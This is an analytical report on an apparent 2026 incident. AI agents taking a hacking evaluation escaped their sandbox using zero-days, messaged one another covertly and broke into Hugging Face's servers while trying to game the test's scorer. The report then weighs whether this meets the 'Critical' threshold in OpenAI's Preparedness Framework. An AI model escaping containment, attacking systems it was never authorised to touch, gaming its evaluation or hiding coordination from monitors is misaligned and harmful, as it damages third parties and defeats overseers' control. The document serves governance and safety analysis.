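# The Hugging Face hack and OpenAI's promise to halt development at "Critical" risk

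## The July 2026 hack and what the experts said about it

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 25 July, the *Fortune* article *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted safety experts who thought the hack appeared to put the models at "Critical", the top risk level in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In that policy, OpenAI had promised to halt further development at Critical until it had specified the safeguards and security standards that the level calls for.

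### The test the models were taking

An AI agent is an AI model with access to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person choosing each one. The models that hacked Hugging Face were running as agents, in many copies at once, on a capability evaluation, which is a test of what a model is able to do. This test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. On each task, the agent has to break into a program and bring back a hidden answer. Some of the tasks may have no known solution, and the agents behind the hack were mostly stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever got a correct answer on 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the hack.

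OpenAI runs such tests in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching anything else. Agents in this sandbox needed to install software packages, so OpenAI deliberately let them reach one internal service that fetched packages from outside. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety contractor at OpenAI, told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that with such a connection the environment was never truly sealed off.

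OpenAI had also tested the models with fewer safeguards than its customers encounter. In its released products, separate programs called classifiers detect and block high-risk hacking activity, and the models themselves refuse many such requests. A test with these safeguards in place would mostly measure the safeguards. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure of the hack that it ran the models without the classifiers and with fewer refusals to estimate their maximal ability.

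Outside researchers differed on how much of the hack to attribute to the models. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the University of Amsterdam social scientist Hannes Cools objected to the idea of an AI going rogue, because people had chosen to switch the safeguards off and the models were following a prompt that asked for complex attacks. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity research fellow at Georgetown University, was more struck by how little direction the models had needed, and called the incident the most autonomous use of a language model in hacking so far. These views are compatible, because Cools was talking about who is to blame and Shea-Blymyer about what the models can do, which is also what OpenAI's risk levels describe.

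The same distinction applies to a figure that OpenAI published in August. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the standard instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. That is good news about how often a model will behave this way, but it has little bearing on whether the model can.

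### The break-in and how it came to light

Agents had already found a way onto the internet in May, and in early July OpenAI repaired the package service after agents disabled it. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents regained internet access through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about and so haven't fixed. The agents also used the package service to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that investigated the agents' behaviour, estimated that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

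Once online, agents searched for material related to their tasks, and Hugging Face was a likely place to find it. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. On 11 July agents combined such credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems and began running commands on its production servers, which run its live service. In under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The intrusion continued until 13 July.

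Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions, the earliest from 9 July, and estimated that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. The whole attack lasted longer because it included groundwork the agents laid elsewhere. The agents tried a great many things, most of which failed, as Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

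OpenAI reported in August that the stolen material had not helped the models score higher, as Booth had understood in July that it had. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer through an easier form of cheating. They carried on because the published description of ExploitGym lists a second condition for passing, which OpenAI's in-house version of the test never checked.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire attack. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. It guessed that the model was either a commercial one whose restrictions someone had bypassed or an openly downloadable one with no restrictions. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether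 the breach had affected its data.

By 19 July, agents were also working their way through OpenAI's internal research systems, and a monitoring tool alerted the company to unusual activity there that day. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had left in an outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while cleaning up after the attack on its systems, which linked the two investigations. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

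So a week passed after the intrusion ended before OpenAI connected it with its own models. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not by default monitor the system it ran evaluations on. OpenAI later confirmed that the automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning had not covered these tests. When the company later ran its current monitors on the records, it concluded that they would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

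The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gathered credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging platform. According to Elastic, a security software company, Hugging Face found that the only customer content involved was test solutions in five datasets. Hugging Face also found no sign of tampering with the public models, datasets or hosted applications on its site, and verified that its published software was clean. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

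By late July OpenAI had identified four accounts, on four services besides Hugging Face, that the models had entered using credentials exposed online. The models used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read what was in the other two.

### Two models with unequal parts

In its 21 July disclosure, OpenAI attributed the hack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model". The term "pre-release" suggested that OpenAI planned to release the unnamed model. On 28 July, OpenAI instead described it as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. The company said that since the hack it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. It added that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol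 was already out, so Forlini was wrong to take this to mean that none of the models involved was intended for the public.

The change of description matters to anyone worried about what OpenAI would sell next. But the experts' question still applies, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a model at Critical risk during development, regardless of release plans.

According to OpenAI, agents running its internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the hack, which included getting onto the internet, carrying out the main chain of break-ins at Hugging Face, and using outside services as staging posts. The model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, and only a small number of staff used it.

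GPT-5.6 Sol agents did less than the other model's agents. One repeated an attack that those agents had already worked out and got a different Hugging Face server to run its code. Hugging Face's controls blocked it when it tried to go further. Another copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one. A third used a credential it had found in the shared messages to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset.

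For a time it was unclear whether more than two models were involved. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told Fortune that the company had mentioned two out of a combination, and Forlini pointed out that this left room for others. The technical report established that only two were involved in the Hugging Face hack. A third took part only in the separate activity inside OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. It was another internal model, from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release, but with different later-stage training.

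The uneven split affects which model the experts' claim can apply to. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, the level below Critical. GPT-5.6 repeated an attack that another agent had worked out, which is weak evidence for raising it to Critical. If the hack shows that any model was at Critical, it is the internal research model.

### What the experts said, and what OpenAI answered

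Nolan referred to several experts and quoted three by name. Their remarks appeared four days after OpenAI's first disclosure and a month before its technical report, when much of the detail above was not yet public. All three work for groups that campaign on AI policy or monitor AI companies, so they are not neutral, but they based their arguments on a public document.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode AI, said that on his reading of the framework, it "looks awfully like" the internally deployed model had met the Critical criteria for cybersecurity. He asked whether OpenAI disputed that designation and whether it planned to have Critical-standard safeguards in place before going any further.

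Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project (the article spells his name Johnson), came closest to saying outright that the models had reached the "Critical" threshold. He thought "a plain reading" of the threshold would put them over it because they had operated independently over a weekend, tried different lines of attack on Hugging Face and chained several zero-days together. But he also gave the best argument against his own view: the framework refers to zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", and nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the flaws in this hack covered that range. He said a model would perhaps have to show something worse, such as an exploit that gives an attacker control over the core of a computer's operating system.

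Peter Wildeford is head of policy at the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit that wants the United States to prepare for AI that matches human thinking. He said that if escaping onto the internet and then attacking another company did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold works. He did not say that the models had crossed it. He also placed the flaw that let the models out in OpenAI's code, which was wrong, or at least loosely put. OpenAI had said on 21 July that the flaw was in another company's software, which OpenAI hosted.

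When Nolan asked whether the models met the Critical standard, an OpenAI spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied it. The spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and an important moment for AI safety. They said the company was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report when the review was done.

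Three days later OpenAI went slightly further. It wrote that once the review was complete, it would take the matter to that committee and to its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that assesses capability levels, "under our Preparedness Framework". That at least acknowledged that the framework was relevant. When OpenAI did raise the possibility of Critical in public, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, it was referring to Astra, and it presented that evidence as separate from the hack.

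### The claim in three steps

The experts ran together three propositions that a reader can test one at a time.

1. OpenAI's framework defines Critical in certain words. In outline, a model qualifies in cybersecurity if it can produce working zero-day exploits across many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from no more than a general goal.

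2. The July hack fits those words. Johnston's doubt about severity belongs here, and it is narrower than it looks: the phrase about severity levels applies to the wording on zero-day exploits, and does not appear in the wording on new kinds of attack.

3. Critical obliges OpenAI to halt. Calvin took this for granted when he asked about safeguards "before proceeding further". Someone could agree with him that the hack fits the definition and still hold that OpenAI owes nothing until its own leadership has declared a model Critical, or that a halt covers only the model in question and leaves the company free to train the next one.

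## What OpenAI's framework says about Critical risk

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, applied during the hack. It replaced the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The framework covers only severe harm, which a footnote defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's other safety work covers lesser harms.

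### Three categories and two levels

Under the framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable. A capability qualifies for tracking if it can be measured and could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.

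Each category has two levels, High and Critical, and the threshold for each is a short description of something a model can do. A High capability significantly increases dangers that already exist. A Critical capability creates a real risk of severe harm by a new kind of route "with no ready precedent". In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps people with only basic training make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a threat with no person involved.

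The levels also differ in when they require safeguards. At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model, and security controls while it develops one. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development. The framework can cover AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they represent a substantial advance in capability.

Each threshold describes an ability, so a model can cross one without having hurt anyone. OpenAI presents the thresholds as the concrete form of its general description of Critical. The most natural reading is therefore that a model crosses a threshold by fitting its wording, and that the general description explains why OpenAI chose the thresholds. Someone could instead read the general description as a further condition, so that the model must also pose an unprecedented danger to thousands of people.

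### The cybersecurity thresholds

A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI gives two ways a model could do this. It could automate entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems that have been deliberately protected against attack, or it could automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", meaning flaws that are useful to an attacker. The worry at this level is that attackers would do more of what they already do, because they would need fewer skilled people.

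OpenAI's reasons for the High threshold include the danger that a model that also has Long-range Autonomy might get around sandboxes and monitoring. Long-range Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Getting around these safeguards would undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. The Critical threshold does not mention sandboxes, so escaping from one is not enough by itself to put a model at Critical.

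The Critical threshold consists of two alternative tests with the word "OR" between them, so a model that passes either one is at Critical.

- The zero-day test asks whether a model with tools can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". It must be able to do this "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention".
- The novel-attack test asks whether a model can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". It must be able to do this "given only a high level desired goal".

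A model could pass the zero-day test without attacking anybody, since developing working exploits is enough, but it would have to develop them for many systems. To pass the novel-attack test, a model has to plan and carry out a whole operation. That test doesn't specify a minimum number of targets or how severe the attack must be. It also doesn't require a zero-day, so a model could in principle pass by combining known flaws in a new way.

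OpenAI's reasons for the two tests differ too. It feared that a model able to exploit all software would let a single actor cause a catastrophe by hacking military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. It regarded novel operations as generally the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". Its examples of novelty were new zero-days and new methods of command-and-control, which attackers use to direct computers they have taken over. A new zero-day might therefore be enough to make an operation novel.

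### The words OpenAI left undefined

Much of the argument over the July hack turns on words that OpenAI used in these tests without defining them.

- "Hardened." Protection comes in degrees, and the High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, which suggests that Critical requires something tougher. The 2023 beta gave one hint. Its example of a high-value exploit, the kind that attackers generally use against hardened platforms, was a "zero-click" attack on Apple's iOS, which takes over an iPhone without the owner tapping anything. That is a very demanding standard, and many companies' servers would fall short of it. OpenAI left the example out of version 2.

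- "Many" and "critical systems." OpenAI gave no number. Critical systems could mean power stations and hospitals, or they could include any software that a lot of other software depends on.

- "All severity levels." Security specialists commonly grade flaws from low to critical, but OpenAI did not say which scale it had in mind. Taken literally, the phrase would exclude a model that found only the very worst flaws, which cannot be the intention. It makes more sense as "up to and including the most severe", and that is the reading behind Johnston's doubt about whether the flaws in the hack were serious enough.

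- "Without human intervention." People build a model's tools, write its instructions and start it running. The phrase must allow some of this, but OpenAI did not say how much.

- "Novel." A strategy might be novel because it uses a technique nobody has seen before, or because it puts familiar techniques together in an unfamiliar order. Most real attacks could count as novel in the weaker sense.

- "High level desired goal." A task description can be anything from one sentence to a plan of attack. Here the beta is more helpful. It put a model at High if it could execute an operation when "provided with a detailed strategy", and at Critical if it could devise the strategy too. What separated the levels was who had made the plan.

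More than a year later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that Astra was at Critical. It explained that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them in "many well-protected systems", with nobody "guiding each step". This is a fairly lenient paraphrase of the zero-day test. It replaces "without human intervention" with the absence of step-by-step guidance, and omits the severity levels and the critical systems. OpenAI wrote it for a general audience after the hack, so it is poor evidence of what the company meant in 2025. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that severity was central to the test.

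### The promise to halt

The promise appears in the table that sets out the thresholds, in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". The only entry for a model at Critical in cybersecurity is an instruction to "halt further development" until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The entries for the other two categories contain a nearly identical sentence.

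Nolan described the promise as a pause until OpenAI could work out better control systems. That is close, but a reader might take it to mean somewhat more than the clause requires. OpenAI must have "specified" what safeguards and security would be good enough, but it does not have to have built them or published the standards. If this were the only rule, the company could end a halt by finishing a document.

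OpenAI also requires any system at Critical to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks during development". Together with the halt rule, this means that OpenAI must stop until it has set the standards, and may then continue only with adequate safeguards in place. The safeguard requirement extends to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. If a system looks likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards before any formal finding. The weak point is that the framework includes no measure of what would "sufficiently minimize" risks. It is also debatable which models a halt covers and what work must stop, as OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 showed.

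OpenAI did not draw attention to the promise. The word "halt" occurs only three times in version 2, once for each category in that table. The main text mentions only safeguards when it discusses Critical models, and so does *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the new version.

In April 2025, OpenAI stated that it did not possess any model with Critical capabilities, and that it expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". The appendices describe the safeguards and security practices that OpenAI had in mind for High, but have no equivalent for Critical. The halt clause in effect covered the possibility that a model would reach Critical before OpenAI had set standards for that level. Version 2 was still in force at the time of the July hack. On 18 August 2026, in its post about Astra, OpenAI said that it would "evolve"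 the framework.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The beta worked differently. It had four risk levels, from low to critical, and OpenAI was to score each model twice in every category, once without safeguards and once with them. With safeguards, a model had to score "medium" or below to be released and "high" or below to be "developed further". OpenAI could therefore keep developing a model that scored "critical" without safeguards, if the safeguards brought its score down to "high" or below.

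OpenAI illustrated the rule with a hypothetical case about cybersecurity. Staff discover a much better way of prompting a model and now forecast that the next model will reach critical cyber risk within six months, when it finishes training. The Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence, and the chief executive agrees. OpenAI then stops training and developing "that model" until safeguards can hold the risk at high or below, and it tightens security against theft. In this example, the company acts on a forecast, months before the dangerous model exists, and stops work on one model.

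The table compares the two versions of the rule on further development.

| | December 2023 beta | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the limit | A model reaches critical risk without safeguards, or OpenAI forecasts that it will | A model reaches a Critical threshold; a forecast triggers extra safeguards, but the halt clause does not mention forecasts |
| What OpenAI must do to continue | Bring the risk down to high or below with safeguards | Specify standards for Critical, then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
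| Evidence about the model's own conduct | "Dependable evidence" that it will not start critical-risk tasks unless someone explicitly tells it to | No equivalent condition, though OpenAI says its approach must be robust to misaligned models |
| Work that makes a model safer | Exempt from the limit | No stated exemption |
| Meaning of "development" | The range of activities that enhance the technology | No definition |

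Neither version is stricter in every respect. "Halt" is blunter than anything in the beta, and on its face it allows no exception for safety work. It also applies until OpenAI has a standard for Critical, whereas under the beta good test results could have kept a dangerous model in development. Those results would have been weak evidence of safety, because the plan was to repeat the capability tests with the safeguards switched on, an approach OpenAI itself called flawed in version 2. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, explained that safeguards usually work when someone simply asks a dangerous question, but a determined user can get around them.

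On the other hand, the beta tied further development to a reduction in risk, while the halt clause ties it to a written standard. The loss of the condition about a model's own conduct also looks significant after July 2026. Stein-Perlman found that condition frustrating because OpenAI never explained how it would gather the evidence, but he thought a model that really met it would be more or less safe. None of the twelve entries in OpenAI's change log for version 2 mentions the change to the rule on further development.

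OpenAI also changed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The beta's zero-day test required exploits "across all software projects", which no attacker could manage. The 2025 wording, "many hardened real-world critical systems", is easier to meet. The stated reason for the test still refers to "all software", apparently a leftover from the beta. The wording of the novel-attack test did not change. Reviewing the new version in May 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the cybersecurity thresholds "reworded but essentially unchanged" (Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). That is right about the novel-attack test, but it misses how much easier the zero-day test had become to meet.

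Version 2 also dropped the beta's category for model autonomy, in which a model counted as critical if it could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems despite the company's current security, or survive and replicate in the outside world. Autonomous replication became a "research category", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds, so no promise to halt applies to it. Zvi wanted the old threshold back, and thought that any of the abilities on the beta's list should already cause serious alarm.

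### How outside readers judged the two versions

Commentators welcomed the beta but had reservations. Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked its separate limit on further training. Stein-Perlman thought its publication was good news for AI safety, but a day later he added to his post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, that the thresholds seemed so high that a system "could very plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category".

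He had a similar worry about version 2, saying its Critical threshold for cybersecurity "sounds extremely high". He also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. But he preferred the new structure, and he credited OpenAI with considering the danger that a misaligned model might cause harm during internal use, which is close to what happened fifteen months later.

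Zvi was harsher, calling version 2 "a rather large retreat on the commitments" because it replaced general limits on release and training with separate safeguards for each risk. He conceded that this made little practical difference for High, since OpenAI could release a dangerous model under either version once it judged the safeguards adequate. His objections to the halt clause were stronger. He knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate at Critical, and he thought a pause had to begin before a model reached that level, because a company that waits for proof of a Critical capability has already built the model it feared.

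Version 2 allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and conclude that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. The provision does not mention the halt clause. The press gave this provision more attention than the halt clause, and some of the coverage made it sound broader than it is. Sharon Goldman and Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said in a LinkedIn message that competitive pressure governed its decisions.

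Other experts Goldman and Kahn quoted were less hostile. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). But he was glad overall that OpenAI had updated a document it was not strictly required to have. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, welcomed the openness but feared that companies would drop risks from their policies just as their models got close to posing them.

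Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reached the most sweeping verdict in September 2025, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They sorted provisions of version 2 on a scale from allowing OpenAI to do something to demanding it. They found requests for safety measures but no demands, and concluded that the framework guarantees no risk mitigation. This result follows partly from their method. They stress that the framework is materially only a PDF file, and by that standard no voluntary policy could demand anything. Their better evidence is the power that the framework leaves with OpenAI's chief executive, which matters for who decides that a model is at Critical. They did not examine the halt clause, which is one of the firmest sentences in the document because it is a direct instruction without qualifiers such as "may" or "strive to".

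## Whether the hack meets the definition of Critical

The halt clause matters for the July hack only if one of the models was at Critical, meaning it could pass either the zero-day test or the novel-attack test. This section examines the internal research model, because GPT-5.6 Sol mostly followed its lead. Both tests concern what a model can do, so a successful attack is good evidence of an ability. But the agents were trying to pass ExploitGym and had no reason to display everything they could do, so the absence of some other kind of attack is weak evidence that a model couldn't carry it out.

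OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, placed GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra below Critical because they could find flaws and pieces of exploits but, in testing, "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". This is close to the wording of the novel-attack test, but it omits the word "novel". On 11 July, agents running mostly on a different OpenAI model began executing commands on Hugging Face's live servers. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI concluded that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments".

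These statements don't contradict each other, because they are about different models. But together they are stronger evidence that the internal research model meets the definition of Critical than anything the experts had in July. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical because it couldn't do something, then reported that agents driven mainly by the internal model had done it.

### The zero-day test

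The agents found and used zero-days. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's disclosure, counted at least three unknown flaws across OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's August documents describe about six, including one that agents used in June to make themselves administrators of the package service. Roughly four were in that service, which is another company's commercial product, and two were in Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, the service's maker helped reproduce the flaws in its product and check the fixes.

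It is harder to say whether the flaws were "of all severity levels". The less severe of the two at Hugging Face exposed secrets from the company's servers. The other let agents run their own commands there, which is close to the worst thing a flaw in an online service can allow. Johnston's doubt was about a deeper flaw, in the kernel, the core of an operating system.

The evidence on that point is against the claim. Agents exploited a kernel flaw on OpenAI's own machines on 19 July, but the flaw was already public. They downloaded an existing exploit and adapted it, which takes skill, but the zero-day test requires a different skill. At Hugging Face, an agent took full control of at least one server's operating system by misusing permissions it had gained through the hacked software, so that step didn't need a new kernel flaw either.

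It is unclear how much weight OpenAI would give to a kernel flaw. In August it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 for security specialists. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI's researchers had used it to find two previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome that could be combined to escape the browser's sandbox, and serious flaws in a mobile operating system, a database and an operating system kernel. The Next Web reported that OpenAI still rated the model High. So helping people find kernel flaws doesn't automatically make a model Critical in OpenAI's view. That may be because people were involved in the search, or because the test requires more than a handful of finds.

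The claim is weakest on "many hardened real-world critical systems". The agents developed zero-day exploits against the systems of two companies, which is not "many" in ordinary English. Counting Hugging Face's 41 compromised servers separately doesn't help, because they ran the same service and had the same flaws. The accounts the agents accessed on other services don't add to the count either, because that access relied on exposed credentials. In its August post, OpenAI described its models as able to find and exploit weaknesses "across multiple computer systems", which is a weaker claim than the definition requires.

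Whether the two systems were "critical" is also debatable. The Hugging Face servers that agents took over process datasets, which makes them less obviously critical than a power station's systems. The package service is a better candidate, because a company that installs software through a compromised service may also install an attacker's code. OpenAI's infrastructure might qualify too, since the framework names it when explaining the test.

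A defender of the claim can fairly reply that the test is about what a model can do, and that these two companies just happened to be in the way. But the evidence for "many" then has to come from outside the hack. ExploitGym can't provide it, because each task specifies the flaw to exploit. Independent testing provides some. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GPT-5.6 Sol found several zero-days in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. OpenAI described the internal research model as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so that model could probably do at least as much.

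However, Irregular added that the previous model, GPT-5.5, had also found the most severe of these flaws, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached a new threshold. If finding several serious zero-days in real products were enough for Critical, GPT-5.5 would arguably have qualified too. OpenAI evidently reads the test more strictly, because Astra was the first model it rated Critical. It used the test's wording to describe Astra as able to develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", according to a headline quoted alongside ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

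The evidence favours the experts on the "without human intervention" criterion. OpenAI cited the hack as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions that "no human directed". In July, Hugging Face had already described the attack as autonomous.

People built the test, restarted it after repairing the package service, and launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious network activity to agents taking ExploitGym and advised that the run did not need to stop. But none of them told the agents what to attack or how. If starting a program counted as intervention, no model could ever meet the definition.

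### The novel-attack test

This test sets no minimum for the number of targets or the severity of the flaws, so the Hugging Face break-in alone could meet it, and Johnston's doubt about kernel flaws doesn't apply.

The agents carried out the attack from end to end. They chose a target, found a way in, built a tool to control the hacked servers remotely, widened their access and copied private data out, but they didn't get what they wanted. Greenblatt and two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked so that they could fool it, and that the agents had not found a general way to do so by 13 July. But the test is whether a model can devise and execute an attack, regardless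 of whether the attack turns out to be useful.

#### The goal

According to Greenblatt and colleagues, OpenAI instructed each agent to break into a particular program through a particular flaw, and warned that the agent would fail if it used any other method. Cools was right that people had asked the models for attacks, but they hadn't asked for the one on Hugging Face.

The definition describes a model "given only a high level desired goal". Read literally, this is a problem for the experts, because the agents had a narrow task and nobody gave them the goal of attacking Hugging Face. But the phrase is meant to limit how much help the model gets. In the 2023 beta, High and Critical differed in who had made the plan. People gave the agents no strategy or target for the attack on Hugging Face. The agents worked out for themselves that breaking into another company might help them pass a test,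 so they had less help than the definition allows.

A better objection is that it's easier to hit a target of your own choosing. Most of the agents' attempts failed, and they pressed on where they found an opening. A criminal who orders a model to break into a particular bank wants that bank, however well it is protected. The agents did have a reason to look at Hugging Face, so they weren't attacking sites indiscriminately. Still, one success against a target they chose can't show how they would do against one that somebody else chose.

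#### Whether the strategy was novel

The hack included new zero-days, one of OpenAI's two examples of novelty. The other example is command-and-control, and the hack's was at least unusual because agents sent instructions to the hacked servers through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform. But human attackers have long hidden such traffic inside ordinary online services, so this was a new variation on an existing technique.

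The most novel feature of the hack was probably that a group of automated agents carried it out. OpenAI called it the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The best evidence against novelty is in the same report, where OpenAI compared the agents' behaviour to coordinated attacks by human groups and wrote that agent collectives "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

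On 21 July, OpenAI called the hack an "unprecedented cyber incident", a phrase that Android Authority and others repeated. The wording resembles "no ready precedent" in the framework's general description of Critical. This is weak evidence that the hack meets the definition, since an incident can be unprecedented because of the attacker even if each technique is familiar.

The hack qualifies if "novel" means what OpenAI's own examples suggest. It probably doesn't if the word means a method of attack that security specialists had never seen in any form, but very few attacks would meet that standard.

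#### Whether Hugging Face was a hardened target

OpenAI described the environments that the agents attacked as "hardened production environments". "Production" refers to systems that run a live service, so the phrase must include Hugging Face's. The word "hardened" is better evidence of strong defences because OpenAI had an interest in not describing its models in the vocabulary of the Critical threshold. That interest outweighed any it might have had in exaggerating the defences after its own had just failed.

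There is other evidence that the defences were real. The agents needed previously unknown flaws to get from a user's account to the servers behind it. Hugging Face's controls stopped a GPT-5.6 Sol agent that tried to extend its access, and the company detected the intrusion itself.

However, the agents needed less than 13 hours to turn one foothold into administrator-level access, and they reached credentials for other internal systems from the servers that process datasets. A very cautious company would expect attacks on servers that open files from strangers and would isolate them from its other systems. Hugging Face's systems seem to fit OpenAI's wording for the High level, "reasonably hardened". They fall well short of the iPhone example in the 2023 beta. "Hardened" without "reasonably" could mean any level of security between the two.

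Simulated attacks are less helpful here than they might seem. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are small, undefended imitations of company networks, and the model starts with access to the network. In results from before GPT-5.6, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a range called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

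GPT-5.6 Sol did better. According to Epoch AI, the institute found that the model could consistently take over a whole simulated network, in attacks that would take human experts several working days. But the network was undefended, so OpenAI could accept this result and still write that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't attack hardened targets. Unlike in the ranges, the agents in the Hugging Face hack had to break in, and they faced a company with working defences.

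In a later evaluation by the institute, which began on 25 July, models from two companies sometimes went beyond the limits of the test. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19 events. These events are evidence of what the model is inclined to do, but they add little on whether it can defeat strong defences.

### One model or many agents

The definition refers to "a tool-augmented model", in the singular, but many agents carried out the hack. Greenblatt and colleagues estimated that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote that pooling their work amplified the agents' capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". Someone could therefore argue that the agents together reached Critical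 but no model did.

The argument conflates models with agents. Seven hundred running copies of a model are still one model, and an attacker who got hold of it could run as many copies as they could afford. The framework also calls for OpenAI to test models with the "best presently-available scaffolds", meaning the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes or divide work among copies. A proper test should therefore run copies of a model together if the model is more dangerous that way.

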